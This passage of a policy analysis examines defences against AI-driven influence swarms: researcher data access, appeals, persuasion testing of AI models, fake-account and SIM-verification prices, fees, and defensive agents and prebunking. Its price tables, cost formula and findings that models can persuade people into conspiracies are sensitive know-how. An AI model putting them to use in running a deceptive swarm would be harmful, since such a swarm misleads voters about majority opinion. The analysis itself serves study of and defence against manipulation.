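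Such strict vetting makes more sense given that institutions anywhere in the world can apply. A regulator has to consider whether a university team could pass a platform's data to someone running an influence campaign. GoLaxy, for example, the Chinese company whose papers describe AI-driven campaigns of this kind, grew out of a state-affiliated research institute. But researchers also need clear guidance on what proof is enough, or the rules will mostly keep out honest applicants with little legal help.

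Demand has been lower than expected. Before the system opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they planned to submit a total of 602 requests within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. After nearly seven months, regulators across the EU had received 49. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported in May that the regulators were still assessing them. Successful applicants must still wait for the platform, which can ask the regulator to amend the request.

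### Rules in Britain and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to publish transparency reports on subjects that Ofcom chooses. It also requires platforms to guard against foreign interference, but that duty would not cover the tram contractor, who doesn't work for a foreign state. A 2025 law lets ministers give researchers a right of access to platform data, but in September 2026 an expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face "significant barriers", as Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

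The United States has no comparable federal right. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed one since 2021, but none has passed. The First Amendment restricts what the government can force a company to say. In 2024, an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation. A duty to report numbers of fake accounts might fare better in court, since companies would be disclosing facts about accounts instead of their views on controversial speech.

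### What happens to one flagged account

Suppose a retired teacher belongs to the residents' association that opposes the tram. The evening before the council vote, she posts the wording and link the association suggested, and a detector flags her account along with several hundred others.

Schroeder and colleagues want the platform to disclose the flag promptly, but they do not specify what evidence it should give or whether it should tell her, a regulator or the public. The DSA requires an explanation only once the platform acts on the flag. Her case would proceed as follows.

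1. The detector flags her account. The platform does not have to tell anyone yet.
2. A moderator suspends the account. The platform must now tell her which rule it thinks she broke, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how she can appeal.
3. The platform sends its reasons to a public EU database, without her name or other personal details. Her neighbours cannot use the database to find out that she was a suspect.
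4. She has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. The platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. She could send it the association's email as evidence.
5. If she loses, she can take the case to an independent dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, but she can still go to court.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to improve legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who appeal against the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits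 to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the changes superficial and lists unjustified account suspensions among the remaining problems.

Even a perfect appeal would come too late for the teacher, because the council votes the next day. A platform could reduce the harm by leaving her post up while a person reviews the case, and suspending her only if the reviewer finds deception. But the contractor's accounts would also stay up during the review, so the platform would need enough reviewers to work quickly before a vote.

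### Informing the public without helping the operator

Disclosure can also teach an operator how to avoid the detector, so the platform could vary how much it discloses, to whom and when. One possible schedule is below.

| Who | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | When the platform restricts the account | The rule, the general kind of evidence and how to appeal |
| Regulator and auditor | Within days | All the evidence, including the detector's settings |
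| Vetted researchers | Within weeks | Account histories and connections, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Public | After a reviewer confirms the campaign | Its theme, size and reach, but not the signals that exposed it |

EU law already works partly this way. Companies can remove details that would expose security weaknesses from their published risk and audit reports, as long as regulators receive the full version.

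Delaying disclosure does harm when a vote is near. If the platform finds the contractor's swarm a week before the council meets and says nothing for three months, it protects its detector but leaves the councillor believing that most people oppose the tram. It could instead announce immediately that one operator ran about 500 accounts opposing the tram. The councillor could then discount those accounts, and the contractor would learn little because it would already have noticed that they were gone.

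But keeping the method secret makes the announcement harder to check. Tram opponents could reasonably suspect the platform of helping the other side, so an auditor or vetted researchers should confirm the finding before the platform announces it.

### Testing how persuasive AI models are

Platforms can see a swarm only once it starts posting, but AI companies can test beforehand how their models could help one. The policy forum proposes standard persuasion tests but does not specify who should run them or what result should delay a model's release.

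AI companies have disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a severe danger. In December 2023, OpenAI made it one of four categories in its first Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such dangers. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, planning instead to address persuasion by investigating misuse and setting usage rules, including limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That November, it reported that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation and that the model had not reached the level of concern. Anthropic published a persuasion experiment in 2024 but did not include a persuasion threshold in its main safety policy.

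EU rules make these differences matter less. A 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk it had dropped from its own framework. Anthropic and Google also signed, but Meta refused. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see little of the results.

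California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it leaves out most political manipulation.

A persuasion score would also only partly measure how useful a model is for running a swarm. Most tests have one model argue with one person, whereas the contractor needs 500 short comments that seem to come from different neighbours. A more relevant test would measure whether many copies of a model can stay in character for weeks, whether their posts lead readers to misjudge what the majority thinks, and whether the model refuses to take part.

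For models that anyone can download, testers should repeat the exercise with the safeguards removed, because an operator could remove them too. The company cannot recall such a model, so it has to test before release if the result is to affect what operators can use.

### When governments misuse the rules

Schroeder and colleagues fear that governments could enforce mandates selectively against platforms they dislike. They also warn that a badly designed rule could stifle decentralised networks, in which many independent servers exchange posts and no company can scan every post. The DSA avoids much of the second problem by reserving its heaviest duties for very large services, but a swarm could then move to smaller ones.

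Transparency rules can become political, as the X case shows. In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision, calling it a secret "censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling reply that the data-access part concerned only information that was already public. In September, the US government announced that it would join X's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

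The Commission has pursued Meta and TikTok as well as X over researchers' access, and it accepted X's plan despite the national regulators' doubts, so it does not appear to be campaigning against one company. X's supporters can still point out that the Commission is a political body that both investigates companies and decides whether to fine them, and that it fined X first. X can challenge the evidence in court, which is an important protection against the abuse that the *Science* authors fear.

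A politician who benefits from a swarm is harder to guard against. Suppose the mayor's party had secretly hired the contractor, and the mayor appointed the head of the local regulator. The regulator could investigate the residents' association and ignore the fake residents. Schroeder and colleagues want safeguards to cover parties, campaigns and officeholders, as well as their contractors and linked media, but these safeguards will not help if the mayor controls who enforces them.

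It would be safer to set the audit criteria before an election campaign begins and give the auditor a term that the mayor cannot cut short. Researchers should also be able to get data without the local regulator's permission, so that they could publish evidence about the 500 fake residents even if the regulator refused to investigate.

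## Can cutting the profits make swarms too expensive to run?

Schroeder and colleagues expect both regulation and voluntary compliance to meet political resistance, so they also want to make manipulation less profitable. The tram contractor can buy ready-made accounts for its 500 fake residents, phone numbers to verify the accounts, and their first followers from businesses that advertise openly. If those businesses had to charge more, or if fake accounts earned less, some swarms might not be worth running.

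### What is for sale, and for how much

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, partly to check that a person is opening the account. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards and pass the codes on to customers. One card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

Cambridge researchers track the prices of these verifications, and two of them, Yara Kyrychenko and Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote the *Science* policy forum. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Malaysiakini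 (2025) later reported a similar gap between platforms for Malaysian numbers, at $0.05 for X and $1.42 for WhatsApp.

Cheap phone numbers often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. If buyers had to pay $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, each working number would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and $0.29 from the second.

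In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) looked at the prices of ready-made accounts. In autumn 2025 they also bought likes, comments, shares and followers for their own non-political posts. Five weeks later, they checked how many of the 30,011 accounts that had delivered this engagement were gone.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
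|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |

The average removal rate was 50 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think high prices partly reflect a platform's efforts to stop people creating fake accounts. VKontakte, a Russian network, fits that explanation. X also removed most of the fakes, but fake accounts there are among the cheapest, perhaps because people who buy likes in bulk don't care what happens to the accounts afterwards.

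Accounts with a history and followers cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) examined 38,253 accounts for sale in the first half of 2024. The median asking price was $17 on X, $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, though sellers may not have received those sums. Prices also vary greatly between shops. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) lists one that charges $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one.

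### Action against sellers

Governments can try to make phone numbers scarcer. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. That comparison suggests regulation can raise prices, but it doesn't show what would happen if another country copied the rules.

Russia provides a partial test. It banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. But sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

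The UK has chosen to ban SIM farms. Its Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to possess or supply one without a legitimate reason. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The ban was due to take effect six months later, so it is too early to see its effect on prices. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* covers legitimate uses of devices that hold several SIM cards.

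Police are already finding some of these farms. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes how a British mobile network shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency to locate and disrupt them. The same month, 15min's *Rygoje išaiškinta „botų“ ferma* reported the discovery in Riga of a farm with 4,450 SIM cards.

A national ban would protect some platforms better than others. On Facebook, the contractor could verify its fake residents with numbers from any country, because readers never see the numbers. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number, so the fake parent would need a local one. Prices before elections fit this explanation. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the countries about to vote rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram. They found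 no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The increases suggest extra demand from influence operations, although the researchers did not observe who was buying.

Restrictions can also affect people who want privacy. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an investigation by The i Paper, found that thousands of Britons use temporary numbers to shop or date online without sharing their own. Many rely on Russian and Chinese companies, which may collect their data.

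Another approach is to target the sellers' income. They mostly take cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments made in the NATO experiment. One seller, apparently Russian, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, or roughly $10,200 a month, through the address that investigators found. It probably has other addresses, but a business of that size might struggle if exchanges refused its money.

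If a seller shuts down, others may take over its customers. SMSActivate, one of four sellers whose prices the Cambridge researchers tracked, according to The Jerusalem Post, shut down without notice in December 2025. The reasons remain unconfirmed, according to Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026), a blog post from within the industry. Comparing the remaining sellers' prices before and after the closure would show how much losing a large supplier affects the market.

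### What 10,000 accounts cost each month

A simple formula shows how these measures would affect an operator's costs:

monthly cost = *N* × (*p*/*L* + *f* + *g*)

*N* is the number of accounts, *p* is the price of each, and *L* is the number of months an account lasts before the platform removes it. An account that costs $3 and lasts three months costs $1 a month to replace. *f* is any monthly fee the platform charges, and *g* is the monthly cost of running the account, including the AI model.

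Suppose an operator has 10,000 accounts that cost $0.30 each to buy and $0.10 a month to run, and that last a year. With no fee, the swarm costs $1,250 a month. If accounts last only one month and the platform charges $1 a month per account, the cost rises to $14,000. Of the increase, $10,000 comes from the fee and $2,750 from the shorter account life.

The running cost of $0.10 a month is a guess. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images, so $0.10 might cover 20. The guess could be too low for agents that read and reply all day, or that each need a separate internet connection. The monthly costs below use published prices and hold that guess constant.

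| What the operator buys | Price each | Lasts 12 months, no fee | Lasts 1 month, no fee | Lasts 1 month, $1 monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, UK number | $0.10 | $1,083 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Verification, US number | $0.26 | $1,217 | $3,600 | $13,600 |
| Verification, WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,850 | $11,200 | $21,200 |
| Verification, Japanese number | $4.93 | $5,108 | $50,300 | $60,300 |
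| Established X account | $17 | $15,167 | $171,000 | $181,000 |
| Established Instagram account | $298 | $249,333 | $2,981,000 | $2,991,000 |

The fee is the biggest factor for accounts that cost a few cents, but even doubling the price of a UK number would add only $1,000 a month if accounts lasted one month. The cost of established accounts depends mainly on how often the operator has to replace them, and hardly at all on the fee.

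At the removal rates in the NATO experiment, an account would last an average of about three weeks on X, four and a half months on Instagram and more than two years on TikTok. The accounts in the experiment were delivering likes and comments in bulk, so accounts in a carefully run swarm would probably last longer.

An operator can also avoid the high price of established accounts by creating its own and running them until they have a history. If the contractor bought 500 verifications at $0.10 and ran the accounts for eight months before the tram campaign, it would spend only $450, provided the platform removed none of them. If half disappeared every five weeks, as in the NATO experiment, it would need to start with about 66,000 accounts to have 500 left, which would cost roughly $17,000. Early detection therefore adds most to the cost of accounts with long histories, such as the fake parent's.

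These costs would deter a spammer sooner than a government. Suppose each of 10,000 spam accounts earns $0.50 a month. The spammer makes a profit of $3,750 a month if the swarm costs $1,250, but loses $9,000 if it costs $14,000. A government seeking to influence an election doesn't need the accounts to earn anything. Even at $14,000 a month, the swarm would cost it only $168,000 a year, less than a thousandth of what US campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. The tram contractor would pay $700 a month for 500 accounts, which is trivial if defeating the line protects a large contract.

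### Who pays a small fee?

Schroeder and colleagues suggest "symbolic subscription fees" to deter botnets. X began testing one in October 2023, charging new web users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, like or reply. People who didn't pay could still read posts and follow accounts. After Fortune (2023) reported the plan, X said the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver". In July 2026, X was still promising results "soon" on *Not A Bot*, its help page for the test.

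Compared with a monthly fee, an annual fee paid in advance puts more of the burden on operators whose accounts keep getting caught. If 10,000 accounts each last a year, a $1 annual fee adds only $833 a month to the operator's costs. If the platform removes each account after a month and the operator replaces it, the fee adds $10,000 a month, while a genuine user still pays only $1 a year.

Even a small fee can exclude people. According to TechFinitive's *X introduces $1 Not A Bot fee to fight spam*, new users had to pay by card, which many poor or young people don't have. Charging everyone $1 a month could drive away genuine users along with the bots, according to an essay in The Conversation. A platform could refund the fee after a year of normal use, or waive it for people who prove they are real in another way, such as with a personhood credential.

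The fee would also give the platform a reason to keep fake accounts, since it would collect $10,000 a month from a swarm of 10,000. To remove that incentive, a regulator could require the platform to give up fees from accounts it later identifies as fake. Paying also should not give an account a badge that looks like verification, as it did with X's blue tick.

### Taking away the money and the reach

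Some fake accounts earn money directly. Beluri and colleagues found 164 accounts for sale whose sellers reported an income, with a median of $136 a month. An account that earned this much could afford a $1 fee, so refusing to pay for content that a swarm has spread would reduce its profits far more than the fee would. This would deter people who use swarms to collect advertising revenue, but not the tram contractor, which expects no income from its posts.

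A poorly written rule could also punish a swarm's victims. If platforms stopped paying for any video that fake accounts had shared, the contractor could have its accounts share a tram supporter's videos to cut off her income. A platform should therefore withhold only the money that fake engagement produced, unless it has evidence that the creator was involved. It should also refund the withheld money to advertisers instead of keeping it.

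Discounting fake engagement in ranking would affect operators who want influence as well as those who want money. Suppose a post against the tram has 40 likes from residents and 500 from the swarm. If the detector identifies 400 of the fake likes, the platform can rank the post as if it had 140 likes instead of 540. It doesn't have to suspend any accounts, so the contractor learns less about which ones the detector has found. But the platform might also discount likes from the residents' association, and a councillor who read the comments would still see those from the contractor's accounts.

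Removing fake accounts does not necessarily remove their effect on ranking. VKontakte removed 96 per cent of the accounts in the NATO experiment, but 70 per cent of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the fake engagement.

Operators can also pay for reach directly. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used fake advertising accounts to buy 206,234 views for €130. Ranking rules would do little against this, since a platform shows an advertisement because somebody has paid for it. The platform would have to check who is buying advertisements and give up the revenue from the buyers it rejects.

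Platforms may be reluctant to cut the profits from swarms. DomainTools argues that product teams often weaken security checks to speed up user growth. Outside pressure may therefore be necessary, and Schroeder and colleagues propose excluding non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets.

### Removing a platform from app stores

App stores have removed social networks before, for other reasons. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr after child sexual abuse material got past the site's filters. The next month, Tumblr banned almost all adult content, including legal material, and Apple let it back in. Apple and Google removed Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple readmitted it a few months later, after Parler tightened its moderation.

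The threat can clearly change a company's behaviour, but Tumblr's response suggests that a threatened platform may remove too much. If a platform risked removal for missing swarms, it might suspend the residents' association along with the contractor's accounts. A regulator would have to penalise platforms for suspending genuine accounts as well as for missing swarms.

Politics can also determine whether a removal lasts. Apple and Google took TikTok out of their US stores in January 2025, when a law against its Chinese ownership took effect. They restored it within a month, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. People who already had the app kept it, and app stores do not control access to websites.

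The companies that run the app stores have conflicts of interest. Google runs a major app store and a large advertising business, and it owns YouTube. If it had to judge whether YouTube complied, it would be deciding whether to punish itself. An independent body would need to make that decision, and there would need to be a right of appeal and smaller penalties before removal.

Advertisers can put pressure on platforms without a regulator, but that pressure is fragile. Several large companies paused advertising on X in 2023 because of antisemitic content. In August 2024, X sued an advertisers' association. Within days, the association closed its programme on harmful content, saying it lacked the resources to continue.

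### Buyers who do not want a profit

Making manipulation less profitable can still affect political operators if they depend on commercial suppliers. In 2019, NATO StratCom COE, the centre that runs the purchase experiments, judged that more than 90 per cent of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. But as many as four in five of the accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content. If ordinary spam became less profitable, some sellers that political operators use might close or raise their prices.

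States can avoid commercial pressure by building their own networks. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, said that state operators often use closed infrastructure, although he suspects that they outsource some work to smaller sellers. Commercial pressure would therefore have the most effect on operations that outsource.

Domestic politicians write the rules, so they could also exempt themselves. The US Do Not Call Registry, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, does not cover political calls, and a law against fake engagement could contain a similar exemption. The safeguards that Schroeder and colleagues want would apply to both politicians and their contractors. If the safeguards left out contractors, the mayor's party could hire an advertising agency, which could then hire the tram contractor, so that nobody in the party bought accounts directly.

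Investigators would still have to establish who paid for fake engagement. The NATO centre found purchased engagement on 721 political pages and 52 government pages in 2019, but opponents can buy fake likes for a politician's page to embarrass the politician or get them punished. The law should therefore penalise buying fake engagement rather than receiving it, and require parties and their contractors to keep invoices that an independent auditor can inspect.

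## Should defenders use AI agents and advance warnings of their own?

Higher costs will not stop an operator who can afford them. Schroeder and colleagues also propose that defenders use AI agents to respond to active swarms, and warn people in advance when they expect one. They attach more conditions to using agents than to any other defence on their list.

If the platform confirms that one operator runs the 500 accounts opposing the tram, a defensive agent could post accurate information in the parents' group, where the fake parent has been complaining about roadworks. Schroeder and colleagues want public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, in addition to the labels, watermarks and independent oversight described earlier. They also want "precision over volume", which rules out answering 500 hostile accounts with 500 friendly ones.

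The authors fear that human voices "could vanish into synthetic content", whichever side produces it. If a swarm posts 500 comments and 40 real residents also comment, the residents account for about 7 per cent of the total. Adding 500 defensive comments would cut their share to less than 4 per cent.

They also call the battlefield "asymmetric". The contractor's accounts can invent stories and pose as neighbours, while honest defenders have to verify their facts before posting and disclose that they are software. Readers who take the fake parent for a resident have no reason to count a labelled agent as one, so labelled agents cannot correct readers' impression of what residents think. Unlabelled agents could shift that impression, but only by posing as residents too.

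Arguing with the fake parent would achieve little, because it has no opinion to change and never gets tired. If the platform ranks posts higher when they get more replies, the argument might reach more people. A defensive agent would have to persuade the real residents reading the thread.

### Can AI talk people out of a false belief?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which the *Science* policy forum cites, is the best-known evidence that conversations with AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Its experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

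1. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it.
2. The model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and the participant rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100.
3. The participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. The model argued against the theory or, in a control group, discussed something unrelated.
4. The participant rated the summary again.

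Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 per cent of the people who had argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found that the effect had not weakened significantly. In a later experiment with 1,224 people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that such dialogues reduced those beliefs too.

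The method also works in reverse. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and found that a model could talk people into believing such theories. A swarm could therefore use the same technique as the defenders.

Accuracy also gives defenders little advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an updated account of the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, by 4.6 percentage points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. A defensive agent that got its facts wrong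 might be just as convincing, so someone would have to check its messages before it posted them.

The effects on political opinions also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conspiracy experiments found no decline, but they followed people for only two months and tested factual beliefs rather than policy views. If opinions about a tram behave like the policy views, the effect of a single correction early in a long campaign may mostly wear off before the vote.

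### Would it work in a comment thread?

A defensive message on a platform would be labelled, brief, public and uninvited. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested versions of labelling and brevity in experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, they changed one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
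| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI only informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| The AI may not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about half the original effect. In the second experiment, a full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message reduced it by 11.8, compared with 1.4 for a chat about something else. An openly labelled agent could therefore still persuade people, possibly with a single message.

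However, even the shortened dialogues in these experiments contained an average of 588 words from the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to human-length messages, it still sent about six per conversation, at about 55 words each. The total of roughly 350 words is far more than most people read in a comment.

The messages in *Just the Facts* also responded to reasons that participants had just typed. On a platform, an agent would have to infer a reader's reasons from past posts. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes a system that identifies people's usual topics and writing style from their Reddit comments. The researchers warn that others could use such personalisation for political manipulation, and they recommend human review, limits on profiling and a way to opt out.

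Public correction may also backfire, because a resident whom an AI agent corrects in front of her neighbours may defend her position instead of reconsidering it. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on replies to hate speech, found studies in which replies reduced further hate and others in which they encouraged more. A meta-analysis of attempts to weaken conspiracy beliefs, covering 28,000 people, also found that results varied widely. The researcher Stasielowicz told PsyPost that a bad intervention "can be worse than no intervention at all".

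The most important factor may be that residents did not ask for the messages. They can scroll past them, and the eight-week chatbot experiment described earlier found only a tiny effect when the chatbot could try to persuade people only once the subject came up.

An alternative is to help residents answer for themselves. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, ran a randomised trial of three AI tools that help ordinary users reply to posts sceptical of vaccines. They think such tools can make people more effective and more motivated to respond. Unlike a labelled agent, a tram supporter who writes with such help is a real resident giving her own view. But if the city gave the tool to its supporters and suggested what to say, it would start to resemble the contractor's app for "cyborg propaganda".

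None of these experiments tested a false majority, and correct facts about the tram's finances would not show readers that the majority is fake. A defensive agent's most useful message might therefore be that one operator runs about 500 of the accounts in the discussion, with a link to the evidence.

### AI-written notes on X

The largest deployment of AI corrections is in X's Community Notes, which attaches short, sourced notes to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have also been able to run AI systems that propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

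Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 per cent in about a year, though AI may not explain all of the growth. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which built the AI writer, so an outside test is valuable.

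In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, MIT researchers Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 fact-checking notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among more partisan raters, especially on the right, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content. The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it changed their beliefs.

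The system meets several of the conditions in the *Science* policy forum. It leaves the decision to people with different views, and X publishes the scoring code and the data. But the AI label appears on the rating form and on a note's detail page, so someone who reads only the note under a post may not realise AI wrote it.

Fact-checking notes can slow the spread of a misleading post. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. But notes seem to do little to change how the person who posted it behaves later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable improvement. A swarm's operator misleads people on purpose, and so has even less reason to stop than these users.

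Community Notes would work much better against the widely viewed false video about James Talarico than against the tram campaign. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, so X's AI writer generally skips posts whose predicted audience is too small. If each of the contractor's 500 comments reached 200 people, most would probably never get a note. And no source could confirm or refute the fake baker's story about lost takings.

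### When the defender is the government

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about who would control defensive agents. Suppose the mayor wants the tram, and city hall runs the agents. A detector flags both the contractor's swarm and the residents' association, whose members did coordinate their posts. The agents then tell everyone, under a clear label, that the opposition is "coordinated". This is literally true, but it lets the mayor use a public defence against manipulation to discredit 500 real critics.

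Watermarks cannot prevent this, because they identify the speaker but don't show whether the target deserved a reply. The independent oversight and public criteria matter more. One safeguard would be to bar the body that verifies campaigns from running the agents. That body could set its criteria before the dispute begins and apply them to campaigns both for and against the tram. A public log of every message would also let journalists check whether the agents had answered only the mayor's opponents.

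Independence from the government would not stop the companies that supply the models from gaining influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could do so by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An oversight body would need to test whether the city's chosen model defended both sides equally well when the facts allowed it.

### Warning people before they meet the swarm

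Prebunking avoids some of these problems because it does not require an agent to enter a live argument. It draws on inoculation theory, the idea that a weakened example of false information can prepare people for the real thing, much as a vaccine made from a weakened germ prepares the body. A prebunking message warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains the trick.

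In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested advance warnings with 5,432 registered voters in the last days before the 2024 US election. An AI system wrote the material, which participants read as an article or discussed with a chatbot. Some learned why particular rumours about voter fraud or electoral rolls were false, while a control group read about other election topics. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours.

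Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers asked again after the election, about a week later for many participants, the difference was 0.20. Belief in rumours about the other topic, which the material had not addressed, also fell by about half a point. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the gain was no longer detectable after the vote.

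These effects are small, and participants encountered the rumours immediately after the lesson. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran a more realistic test in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They showed prebunking videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked a question within a day of viewing. Among 22,632 users, those who had seen a video were about 5 per cent better at recognising manipulation techniques. The test did not establish whether they also believed or shared fewer false posts.

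A cheap video that reaches millions could still be worthwhile with an effect of that size. Linegar and colleagues found that the articles reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot, though only a tenth of participants received an article, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Because the effect fades, a city that warned residents about fake accounts eight months before the tram vote would probably need to repeat the warning.

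### Do warnings make people distrust one another?

A warning can help people recognise fakes or just make them suspicious of everything. Suppose a resident reads comments from 80 real neighbours and 20 swarm accounts. Before any warning, she suspects 10 of the fakes and 8 of the real neighbours.

| After the warning | Fakes she suspects | Real people she suspects |
|---|---|---|
| She has become better at telling them apart | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
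| She has only become more suspicious | 15 of 20 | 22 of 80 |

A study that counted only the fakes she caught would rate both outcomes as equally successful. In the second case, though, she catches five more fakes but also distrusts 14 more neighbours, and some attackers want to cause that distrust.

Researchers have disagreed about whether prebunking makes people better at judging news or just more suspicious of it. An earlier re-analysis concluded that two popular prebunking games mainly made players more likely to call any news false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then examined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*,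 calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier work, which covered only eight studies. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has a stake in the answer because he helped develop modern prebunking and co-wrote the *Science* article. Still, the larger sample makes the favourable result more credible.

People may already be suspicious enough of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

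All of this research concerns news, whereas a warning about swarms would ask people to doubt that apparent members of their community are real. An experiment that van der Linden published in 2017 came closer to this, using a petition in which thousands of supposed scientists denied that humans are causing dangerous climate change. The warning explained that some of the signatures were fake, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. According to 1619 Education, people who received a detailed warning and a message about the real scientific consensus then estimated agreement among scientists at about 84 per cent.

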